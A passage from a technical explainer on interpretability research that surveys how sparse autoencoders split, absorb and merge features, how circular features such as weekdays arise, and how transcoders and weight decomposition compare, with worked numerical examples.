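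The test also distinguished a trained network from an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the proportion of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic explanations could still score highly.

### Whether more data helps

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, list four conditions under which autoencoders trained on more and less data should eventually agree:

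- Both runs have the same training objective.
- Averages over the sample approach the true averages as the data grow.
- Training gets close to the best solution.
- The features are identifiable.

More data can help meet the second condition and perhaps the third, but not the fourth, because more points from the first cloud would still fall on the same line.

One experiment compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the proportion of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. For ReLU autoencoders it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Reconstruction error came close to the reference's with much less data, so a researcher who watched only that error could stop training long before the latents settled.

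Ghosh and colleagues also used a looser test, which a latent passes if its encoder and dictionary vectors lead to the same partner, however dissimilar the two latents are. Even with 5 million tokens, 67% of BatchTopK latents passed. This may be weak evidence about what the autoencoders learned. In two of the three matched pairs listed in the study, the latents have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement could be left over from the start of training, and the results would not be comparable with those for different seeds.

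Gerasimov and colleagues changed the seed while increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The proportion of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so more training seemed unlikely to remove the rest.

### Stable subspaces with unstable directions

The dictionary vectors of the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and in much the same part of the space from run to run, so the unstable latents were not simply noise. The main axes of the unstable vectors in one run described the unstable vectors in another almost as well as they described the vectors they were computed from. The round Gaussian cloud is a simple case of this, since every analysis would find the same plane but could choose different axes within it.

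To test whether crowding alone could have this effect, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions. The directions of 80 features were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They recovered the 20 in the plane in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true directions less well, although the subspace they found for these features was partly consistent across runs.

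The sparse-dictionary theorem of Peng and colleagues does not cover such a plane, because any three directions in it are linearly dependent. The other 80 features remain recoverable, which suggests that some features in a layer can be identifiable even when others are not.

In a real network, a stable subspace with unstable directions could mean that separate features exist but lie too close together for the autoencoder to resolve. It could also mean that the network represents one property in several dimensions with no preferred axes. In both cases, a researcher could reasonably measure or remove the activation's whole component in the subspace, but would have little reason to treat any one latent there as a unit of the network.

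The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the artificial example. The unstable vectors effectively spanned about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so the subspace is far larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

They also used the agreement between runs to build a better dictionary. They pooled the dictionary vectors from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. But the extra training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

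## How sparsity splits, absorbs and merges features

Repeated training runs can produce the same wrong dictionary if it scores better on the training objective than the correct one. This can happen even when an autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are features.

Suppose that "animal" has the direction w₁ and "dog" has the direction w₂. The two directions are orthogonal and have length one, and each feature has strength 1 when active. Every dog is an animal, so a text about a dog has the activation w₁ + w₂, while a text about any other animal has the activation w₁. Let 10% of texts be about dogs, 30% about other animals and the rest about neither. Two dictionaries reconstruct all these activations exactly:

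| Dictionary vectors | Latents for other animals | Latents for dogs | Average sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.50 |
| w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.44 |

The L1 penalty is proportional to the last column, so training favours the second dictionary, whose "animal" latent is inactive on dogs. A limit on the number of active latents has the same effect, because the second dictionary needs only one latent for a dog. The following encoder produces its values:

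z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − w₂) · h), z₂ = ReLU(√2 w₂ · h).

For a dog, the first product is 1 − 1 = 0 and the second is √2.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption because the "dog" latent absorbs part of the "animal" direction. They also proved that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases. Their proof uses a number δ that runs from 0 for the true dictionary to 1 for full absorption. The encoder vector for "animal" is w₁ − δw₂, and the dictionary vector for "dog" is w₂ + δw₁. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average sum of latents is 0.3 + 0.1(2 − δ), which falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as δ increases.

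In this proof, the dictionary vector for "dog" gets longer as δ increases, although most autoencoders keep these vectors at length one. With the length fixed at one, the average sum is 0.3 + 0.1(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which still falls steadily as δ increases, reaching 0.44 at δ = 1. Training that started from the true dictionary would therefore move away from it.

This example does not meet the conditions of the recovery principle, because "animal" is never inactive when "dog" is active. But absorption can also occur when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. In one experiment by Chanin and colleagues, it did so 5% of the time. The latent for the general feature had a value of 1.00 when that feature occurred alone, but only 0.67 when both were present.

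### Exceptions in first-letter latents

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model by studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word. This property is convenient because the right answer is always known. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then searched each Gemma Scope autoencoder for the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. None of the autoencoders matched the probes' accuracy.

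One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", but it was inactive on "short", which the model could spell. A second latent, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its dictionary vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active as the first latent usually is, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

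Removing this latent's contribution affected the model's choice of letter far more than removing any other latent's. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent's dictionary vector. This is good evidence that the model used the "starts with S" direction for "short" too, and that the exception came from the autoencoder.

The researchers counted a case of absorption when three conditions held:

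- The probe identified the letter correctly, but all the main latents for that letter were inactive.
- Removing one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer.
- That latent's direction partly matched the probe's.

They found such cases in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found them more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low because it leaves out words where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed direction.

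Absorption is difficult to notice by reading the texts that activate a latent, because the texts where it should activate but doesn't are not among them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to monitor a model for something like deception.

### Splitting in large dictionaries

Larger dictionaries also tend to split a feature into several more specific latents. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lower-case l. They did not consider this a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and either description may be useful.

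Splitting is more harmful when the general latent disappears. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "punctuation" latent that splits into latents for full stops, commas and question marks. The network may use the general property, but no latent represents it any longer.

They also describe how sparsity can favour latents for combinations of independent features, such as "red triangle". Suppose every activation represents one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. A dictionary of 20 latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to represent a red triangle. A dictionary of 100 latents, one for each combination, needs only one, and its latent activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2. The colours and shapes vary independently, as James's law requires, but the sparse objective still favours the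 combinations if the dictionary has room for them. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues does not rule this out because it does not cover dictionaries with more latents than features.

Makelov and colleagues gave a more extreme example, in which the activations come from two Gaussian clouds and a dictionary of 1,000 random latents can have a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Suppose the clouds lie in a plane, with centres at (10, 0) and (0, 10) and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and only one latent can be active per activation. The best two dictionary vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each latent can match an activation's distance along its vector but not its sideways deviation, so the average squared error is 1. With 1,000 random directions, one usually lies within half a degree of the activation, and the average squared error is about 0.002, even though none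 of these latents represents a cloud. In a space with many dimensions, random directions would lie much further from most activations, so a dictionary would need far more of them to gain the same advantage.

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka training is meant to keep general latents intact in a large dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder reconstructs each activation five times, using only the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 or 30,720 latents, and then all of them. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors, plus a term for dead latents.

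Suppose the smallest dictionary in the animal example contains only the latent for w₁. The squared error for a dog is 1 if this latent is active and 2 if it is inactive. Dogs make up 10% of texts, so leaving the latent inactive on dogs would raise the small dictionary's average error from 0.1 to 0.2. The larger dictionary's "dog" latent cannot reduce this error, because the small dictionary doesn't include it.

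With an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate in the first-letter test was 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.05 for the Matryoshka one. The ordinary autoencoder typically needed three latents to represent a first letter, while the Matryoshka autoencoder needed one. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words and names, but in a dictionary of 1,000 the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had a latent for "Lily" and a general latent that was also active on "Lily".

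With Matryoshka training, the reconstruction was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. On a model trained to play chess, the method brought no clear improvement and was somewhat worse when many latents were active.

### Merging in small dictionaries

When the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka autoencoder has only one latent for animals and dogs, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing the two directions, so that the latent matches neither feature. If the dictionary vector is w₁, the average squared error is 0.1, all of it from dogs. The vector 0.96w₁ + 0.29w₂ reconstructs other animals slightly worse but dogs much better, which reduces the average error to 0.07, the lowest a single latent can achieve.

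Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, called this kind of merging "hedging" and found the same minimum when they plotted the loss for these frequencies. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent hedging, because dogs are always animals, so the mixed latent is active no more often than a pure one. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. In their experiment with two independent features, the single latent represented only one of them.

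One experiment measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continuing training. If an old latent's dictionary vector had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the vector should lose that part. The experiment compared this change with what random directions would give, and with the change in autoencoders trained for the same time without added latents. Hedging was much more common in small dictionaries, but it still occurred in the largest, which had 65,536 latents.

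In one test, they added a single latent, which came to represent links to CSS files, the style sheets of web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

A smaller dictionary therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Matryoshka training also increases hedging because it includes small dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging and absorption by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Giving each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several measures, but they don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

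### Choosing how many latents are active

Features can also merge when the dictionary is large enough but too few latents are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An autoencoder with an average of 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. With a limit of five, every latent was a mixture of features. This second autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would favor the incorrect dictionary.

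Allowing 18 active latents also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct. Autoencoders recovered more easily during training when the limit started too high than when it started too low. Those that started with 20 active latents and moved gradually to 11 found the true features, while those that started with two did not fully recover.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a measurable sign that latents were mixing features. Latents that contain parts of the same features should have more similar dictionary vectors, and in the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the correct number of active latents. Using this measure, they estimated that Gemma 2 2B needs about 200 active latents per token. Small groups of latents also worked best as probes at about that number. Many public autoencoders use fewer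 than 100.

The estimate is rough, since the measure was sometimes nearly flat over a wide range. In the first-letter experiments, latents were cleanest at lower numbers, about 25 to 50 active per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others, so there may be no single correct number. Part of the absorption that Matryoshka training removed could have come from an unsuitable sparsity setting, because 40 active latents is well below their estimate for the same model.

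### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse absorption and merging as results of the same trade-off. They describe a dictionary with three numbers:

- The rate is the average number of active latents.
- The distortion is the average squared reconstruction error.
- The polysemanticity is the average over all latents of 1 − c², where c is the cosine between a latent's direction and the closest true feature direction. It is zero if every latent matches a feature.

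For the animal example, these numbers are as follows:

| Dictionary vectors | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ alone | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 (absorption) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.96w₁ + 0.29w₂ alone (merging) | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

In the first two rows, the rate and the distortion add up to 0.5, the average number of active features. Mencattini and colleagues prove that the sum equals this average for any dictionary without polysemanticity if the feature directions are orthogonal and all strengths are 1. Leaving out a feature lowers the rate by its frequency and raises the distortion by the same amount. Only a mixed dictionary can have a lower total. Absorption lowers the total by 0.1, which is how often the two features occur together.

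A more general theorem, which needs no such assumptions, states that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never reduce the lowest rate possible at a given distortion. This follows from the definitions, since a stricter limit only removes dictionaries from consideration, and for some data the lowest rate may not rise at all. The more informative result is that the size of the rise depends on how often features occur together. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is a problem of the data, which new designs and training methods need to take into account.

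Changing the training data may also reduce absorption. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." to disrupt the usual combinations. It tested Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, using a score that is higher when there is less absorption. Masking raised the score from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active latents per token and from 97.4 to 98.8 with 40, but slightly lowered it with 80 or 160. It is unclear why masking reduced absorption, since it cannot create examples of dogs that aren't animals.

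Measuring polysemanticity directly requires the true feature directions, which are unknown in a language model. Mencattini and colleagues reasoned that any good substitute measure should show the same trade-off, and tested existing measures on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. None of the widely used measures clearly showed it. Scores based on a language model's explanations of latents did worse than much simpler measures.

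Trained autoencoders may not reach the dictionaries that minimise the loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty on artificial activations with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features were nested, meaning that they occurred only together with another, as dogs do with animals. Without nesting, about eight features were active at a time. None of the autoencoders recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met a strict definition of merging two. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but most latents were far from any true feature, and the share of latents that were active was much larger than the share of features. Longer training made little difference.

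These results come from one basic design, and doubling the number of latents helped somewhat. They suggest that proofs about the lowest loss can explain why training favours certain errors but cannot predict what a particular autoencoder will learn. The main evidence for absorption in language models is therefore the first-letter experiments, which found it in trained autoencoders.

### Whether any dictionary size is right

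Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units, meaning one complete list of elementary features. If features merge in small dictionaries and split in large ones, a size in between might have given such a list. Leask's team compared dictionaries by stitching, adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one or exchanging them for similar latents. According to Bussmann and colleagues, Leask's team found that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented something new. The others represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

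Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first, to find out whether latents have parts. A latent for "Einstein" can break down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Bussmann and colleagues used this method to compare an ordinary autoencoder with a Matryoshka one, using dictionaries of 36,864 latents. The second autoencoder had a quarter as many latents, with an average of four active at a time. It explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary autoencoder's dictionary vectors and 42% in the Matryoshka autoencoder's, so Matryoshka latents seem to share fewer parts.

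This is good evidence that latents are often not elementary, but their parts may not be elementary either. The second autoencoder is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so it can split and absorb features as the first one can.

Perhaps canonical units are unnecessary. A biologist can correctly describe the same animal as a mammal, a dog or a poodle. Similarly, separate latents for French recipes and French poetry are of little use for detecting French text, but someone studying recipes might want both. On this view, dictionaries of different sizes describe a network at different levels of detail, and a researcher can choose the size that suits the task. Matryoshka training puts several levels into one dictionary.

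This reply works for harmless splitting, as with capital and lower-case L, but not for absorption. "Animals except dogs" is not a more detailed description than "animals", and in the case of "short" the network used the general direction even though the latent's activity missed it. The reply doesn't justify merging either, because a mixture of "animal" and a little "dog" is not a property at any level. It also doesn't help researchers find out which levels the network uses, because they choose the dictionary's size and sparsity before training. Matryoshka training reduces the need to choose a single size, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity settings.

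## Features that are not one direction in one layer

A sparse autoencoder of any size treats a feature as one direction in the activations of one layer. The day of the week may not fit this description. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and a larger language model, Mistral 7B, both arrange the days around a circle in calendar order. Both models do the same with the months, and GPT-2 also does so with the years of the twentieth century.

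To find these circles, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by similarity, reconstructed activations using only one group at a time, and plotted the results.

### When a feature has irreducible dimensions

A point on a circle has two coordinates, so we could say that the day is really two features, one per axis. Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts in either of two ways:

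- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- The parts are alternatives that never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two measures of how close they come. The first is how much you can learn about one coordinate from the other, after rotating the axes to make this as small as possible. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. If ten equally common breeds each have their own direction, 90% of dogs have the value zero for any given breed. If seven equally common days lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, a narrow band can contain only two of them, or 29% of the points.

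Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the days ranked 9th on a combination of the two measures, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the measures put the months 105th, so the ranking is only a rough guide. The measures also describe only how activations are distributed, so a model might not use a circle that scores well.

### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activation for the named day to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation, outside the circle's plane, to its average. If Thursday's point replaces Monday's in this example, a model that uses the circle should shift its answer from Wednesday towards Saturday.

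In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this change affected the answers nearly as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane therefore carries most of the information these models use about the starting day. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so having a circle is not enough to do the calculation.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus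 100, in over 60% of cases and never named a month.

The model computed the right sum even for many questions it got wrong. For example, it could not correctly name the month twenty months after October, but its activations often represented 30, the sum of 10 (for October) and 20.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. These neurons store the sum as positions on several other circles, with periods such as 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the number 14 has the same position as 4 and 24. The weekday and month circles thus seem to give the model its starting point, while the calculation uses different features, most of which also need two dimensions.

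### Circles made of ordinary features

A circle can also arise from features that each have a single direction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on Wikipedia passages, each reduced to a list of which of 10,000 words it contained. The network only had to record whether each month's name was present, not where the month falls in the year. Even so, the months' directions formed a circle when plotted along their two main axes.

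Words that often occur together can help to reconstruct one another. Suppose two words nearly always appear in the same passages, and the network stores both in one dimension as the same vector, of length 0.71. A passage with both words has an activation of 1.41, and projecting it onto the vector gives 0.71 × 1.41 = 1 for each word. Half of each reading comes from the other word, so the interference is useful. If only one word is present, both readings are 0.5 instead of 1 and 0. Two perpendicular vectors of length one would avoid that error, but their squared lengths would add up to 2 instead of 1. Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the arrangement with the smaller total.

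January occurs more often with December and February than with August, so its direction is closer to theirs. A linear decoder still recovered each month with an R² of 0.98. Two dimensions could hardly encode the presence of twelve words so accurately, so the months must also differ in dimensions that the plot leaves out. The circle disappeared in larger networks, which had room for perpendicular directions.

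Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a geometric pattern matches the way properties occur together in the data. They trained another small network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no co-occurrence pattern, but the network still arranged the cities as a map because the task required coordinates. Keeping only the map coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

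The test is harder to apply to days in a language model, because the names of days are correlated in text and the model also has to calculate with them. The circle may also represent times between neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday, as it should if the circle represents continuous time.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar but small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of about the same size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along the difference between late and early times, a direction outside the circle, changed it by one to two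 hours.

The space between days on the circle does not seem to represent uncertainty. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

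Some researchers conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Their evidence from sensitivity is the weakest, because they do not know how reliably low sensitivity marks the states a model uses. Their experiments on time and uncertainty are more convincing. Seven ordinary features with overlapping directions may therefore describe the activations for days about as well as one circular feature. This might not hold for temperature or colour, which have meaningful intermediate values.

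### How a dictionary covers a curve

A count of characters also has many closely spaced values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Attention heads then twist this curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The researchers confirmed their account with interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the count. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* examined a small network trained on the same kind of task and found that removing the dimensions used for counting had no effect early in training, but came to matter as the curve formed.

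In Haiku, families of latents divide the curve between them, so that each responds to a limited range of counts. We can see why a sparse autoencoder would do this by considering activations spread evenly around a circle of radius one. If only one latent can be active at a time, the best dictionary spaces its vectors evenly:

| Latents | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.065 |
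| 14 | 0.017 |
| 28 | 0.004 |

Doubling the number of latents reduces the error to about a quarter. If two latents could be active together, four latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) would reconstruct every point exactly. But the L1 penalty for a point midway between two adjacent directions would be 1.41 times as large as with one latent pointing at it. The penalty therefore favours many specialised latents, as it does when features split.

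Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish capture, in which a small fixed group of latents describes a whole curve, from tiling, in which each latent covers a section. They tested L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, using curves for properties such as temperature, colour and years. On average, reconstruction kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions that the curve occupied. Many latents covered overlapping sections, and the autoencoders achieved neither compact capture nor neat tiling. On the curve for years, most autoencoders had some latents that represented the decade and others that were active for years with the same last digit.

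Continuous curves may also explain some of the differences between training runs. If activations evenly cover a circle, rotating all the dictionary vectors by any angle leaves the error unchanged, so two runs can learn different latents that represent the circle equally well. The subspace would then be stable across runs while the directions within it varied, which is the pattern Gerasimov and colleagues looked for. This would not happen with seven tight clusters, because the clusters determine where the vectors should point.

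To recover the whole curve, researchers must find out which latents belong together. Latents for distant sections of the curve may have very different dictionary vectors, so Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This separated the latents for colours, days and temperature better than comparing their vectors, though the test used only three latents per concept. The method also found a group that nobody had specified in advance, related to measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

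T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found latents in openly available models that each respond most strongly at a certain position in a line of text. It also reports that the latents' automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

### What reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction residual is the part of an activation that the autoencoder does not reproduce:

r = h − ĥ.

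In the earlier example, the activation (2, 0.1) had the reconstruction (1.8, 0), leaving a residual of (0.2, 0.1). Researchers sometimes call a dictionary's accumulated residuals its dark matter. If dark matter consists of rare features that the dictionary has not learned yet, larger dictionaries should gradually remove it.

A simple test is to predict the residual from the activation with a linear map. Each missing feature adds its own direction to the activation, so a linear map may be able to read it. It can also predict errors of scale. If every latent is 10% too small, for instance, the residual is a tenth of the activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear map could predict about half of the residual, and over 90% of the variation in its length. Larger dictionaries leave a smaller residual, but it is largest on mostly the same passages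 as with smaller dictionaries.

Curved features might account for some of the other half. With seven latents around a circle, the residual points one way just before each dictionary vector and the opposite way just after it. In this example, the best linear map predicts only about 6% of the residual's variance, even though the dictionary has not missed any feature. Adding latents would shrink the residual but leave an even smaller share of it linearly predictable.

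Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on a layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. He then trained a second model to predict the residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This model could use the latents singly and in pairs, and its predictions reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%. Claflin suggests that networks have a separate way of encoding how features combine, such as "surprise" with "birthday" or with "diagnosis".

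But 95.5% of the correction came from terms that each used a single latent. Adding such terms is equivalent to changing the dictionary vectors, since zᵢDᵢ + zᵢvᵢ = zᵢ(Dᵢ + vᵢ). This could not have helped if the vectors had already been the best ones for those latents. Much of the gain may therefore have come from incomplete training of the autoencoder, or from reconstructing with only 250 latents at a time in this comparison. Only the remaining 4.5% of the correction can be evidence for features that exist only in combinations.

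### Features across layers

Some features persist through many layers. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found the plane representing days of the week with an autoencoder trained on layer 8, then changed the model's answers by intervening on that plane in layer 6. This worked about as well as intervening in layer 8. If each layer had its own autoencoder, such a feature would appear several times, with no indication that it was the same one.

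A crosscoder avoids this repetition by reconstructing several layers at once. Each latent has one value but a different dictionary vector for each layer, so it can represent a feature whose direction gradually changes across layers. Suppose "French" has the direction (1, 0) in one layer and (0.6, 0.8) in the next. A single crosscoder latent can use both vectors, while two ordinary autoencoders would each need a separate latent.

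Crosscoders still describe activations, not the steps that produce them. Storing results and computing them place different demands on a network. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

A transcoder imitates the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that contains the neurons. The MLP reads an activation x and adds an output y to the residual stream. The transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads x and is trained to reproduce y. A latent therefore represents a rule, such as "if the text is about France and includes a question about a capital, add the direction for Paris". Researchers can also calculate how one latent affects another in a later layer. If the first has the dictionary vector (0.6, 0.8) and the second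 has the encoder vector (1, 0.5), their dot product is 1, so when the first latent has a value of 2, it adds 2 to the input of the second, not counting effects that pass through other components.

Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders in 2025 to trace how models produce their answers. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can therefore represent a feature that several layers strengthen in turn, which would otherwise appear as a chain of nearly identical latents.

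Transcoders never imitate a layer perfectly, so the researchers add an error term to each layer to make up the difference. They then trace influence back from the output to the words of the prompt. The replacement score is the share of this influence, weighted by strength, that comes from the prompt through latents rather than from an error term. If errors supply 20% of the influence at each step, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after two steps and about 0.33 after five, so even fairly accurate transcoders can explain little of a long computation.

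Latents can score highly without following the network's own steps. If one layer detects France and the next uses that to produce Paris, a cross-layer latent could learn to write Paris into the second layer directly. The output would be right, but the explanation would leave out a step that the network performs.

### Decomposing the weights

Another option is to divide up the network's weights, since they determine every computation it performs. The aim of parameter decomposition is to split the weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components needed for any one input.

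The three directions at 120 degrees provide a small example. A network that stores them has the weight matrix

W = [1, −0.5, −0.5; 0, 0.87, −0.87],

in which each column is a feature direction and each row belongs to a neuron. We could split W into two components by row. The second and third features would then each need both components, because their directions involve both neurons. If we split W into three components by column, each feature needs only one. With only the first feature active, the first column alone gives the same activation and readings as the full matrix. The second split is better by the standard of using few components, and it recovers the features even though there are more of them than neurons.

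Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds such components by training. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the most important components and penalises any change in the output. On the version of the toy model with five features in two dimensions, it found one component for each feature.

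Gradients can misjudge the effect of removing a component, and the method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey later that year, learns to predict how important each component is on a given input. During training, it shrinks the components it predicts are unimportant by random amounts, and the output should stay the same regardless of the amounts. Each component is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes another. These matrices take little memory to store, but a mechanism that works on a circle needs at least two, so researchers still have to decide which components belong together.

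The column split also depends on sparsity. When the first two features are active together and interfere, reproducing the full matrix's output takes both components. On inputs where many features are active, the decomposition would hardly simplify the network. A decomposition that needs few components on the training data may need many on other inputs.

Researchers can also train a network in which nearly all the weights are zero, instead of decomposing a finished one. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons. Limiting how many neurons are active is a different restriction, and Bricken and colleagues found that it can still leave a neuron with several meanings. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with sparse weights and found that these models used smaller and more understandable sets of connections for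 simple tasks than ordinary models did. Sparse weights make a model less capable for the same amount of computation, and researchers cannot use this method to explain a model already trained without it.

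## Testing whether an isolated feature is the network's own

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition return a list of components for any network. Some of those components may reflect the text, the training objective or the random starting weights more than anything the network has learned. The evidence needed to rule this out depends on what a researcher is claiming.

### Six claims about a feature

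The claims that a feature is present, readable or correctly identified concern the activations alone. Shi and colleagues place three further claims above them, which concern what the network does with those activations. The table applies all six to a feature for French text:

| Claim | Evidence for a French feature |
|---|---|
| Present | Some method predicts whether a text is French better with the activation than without it |
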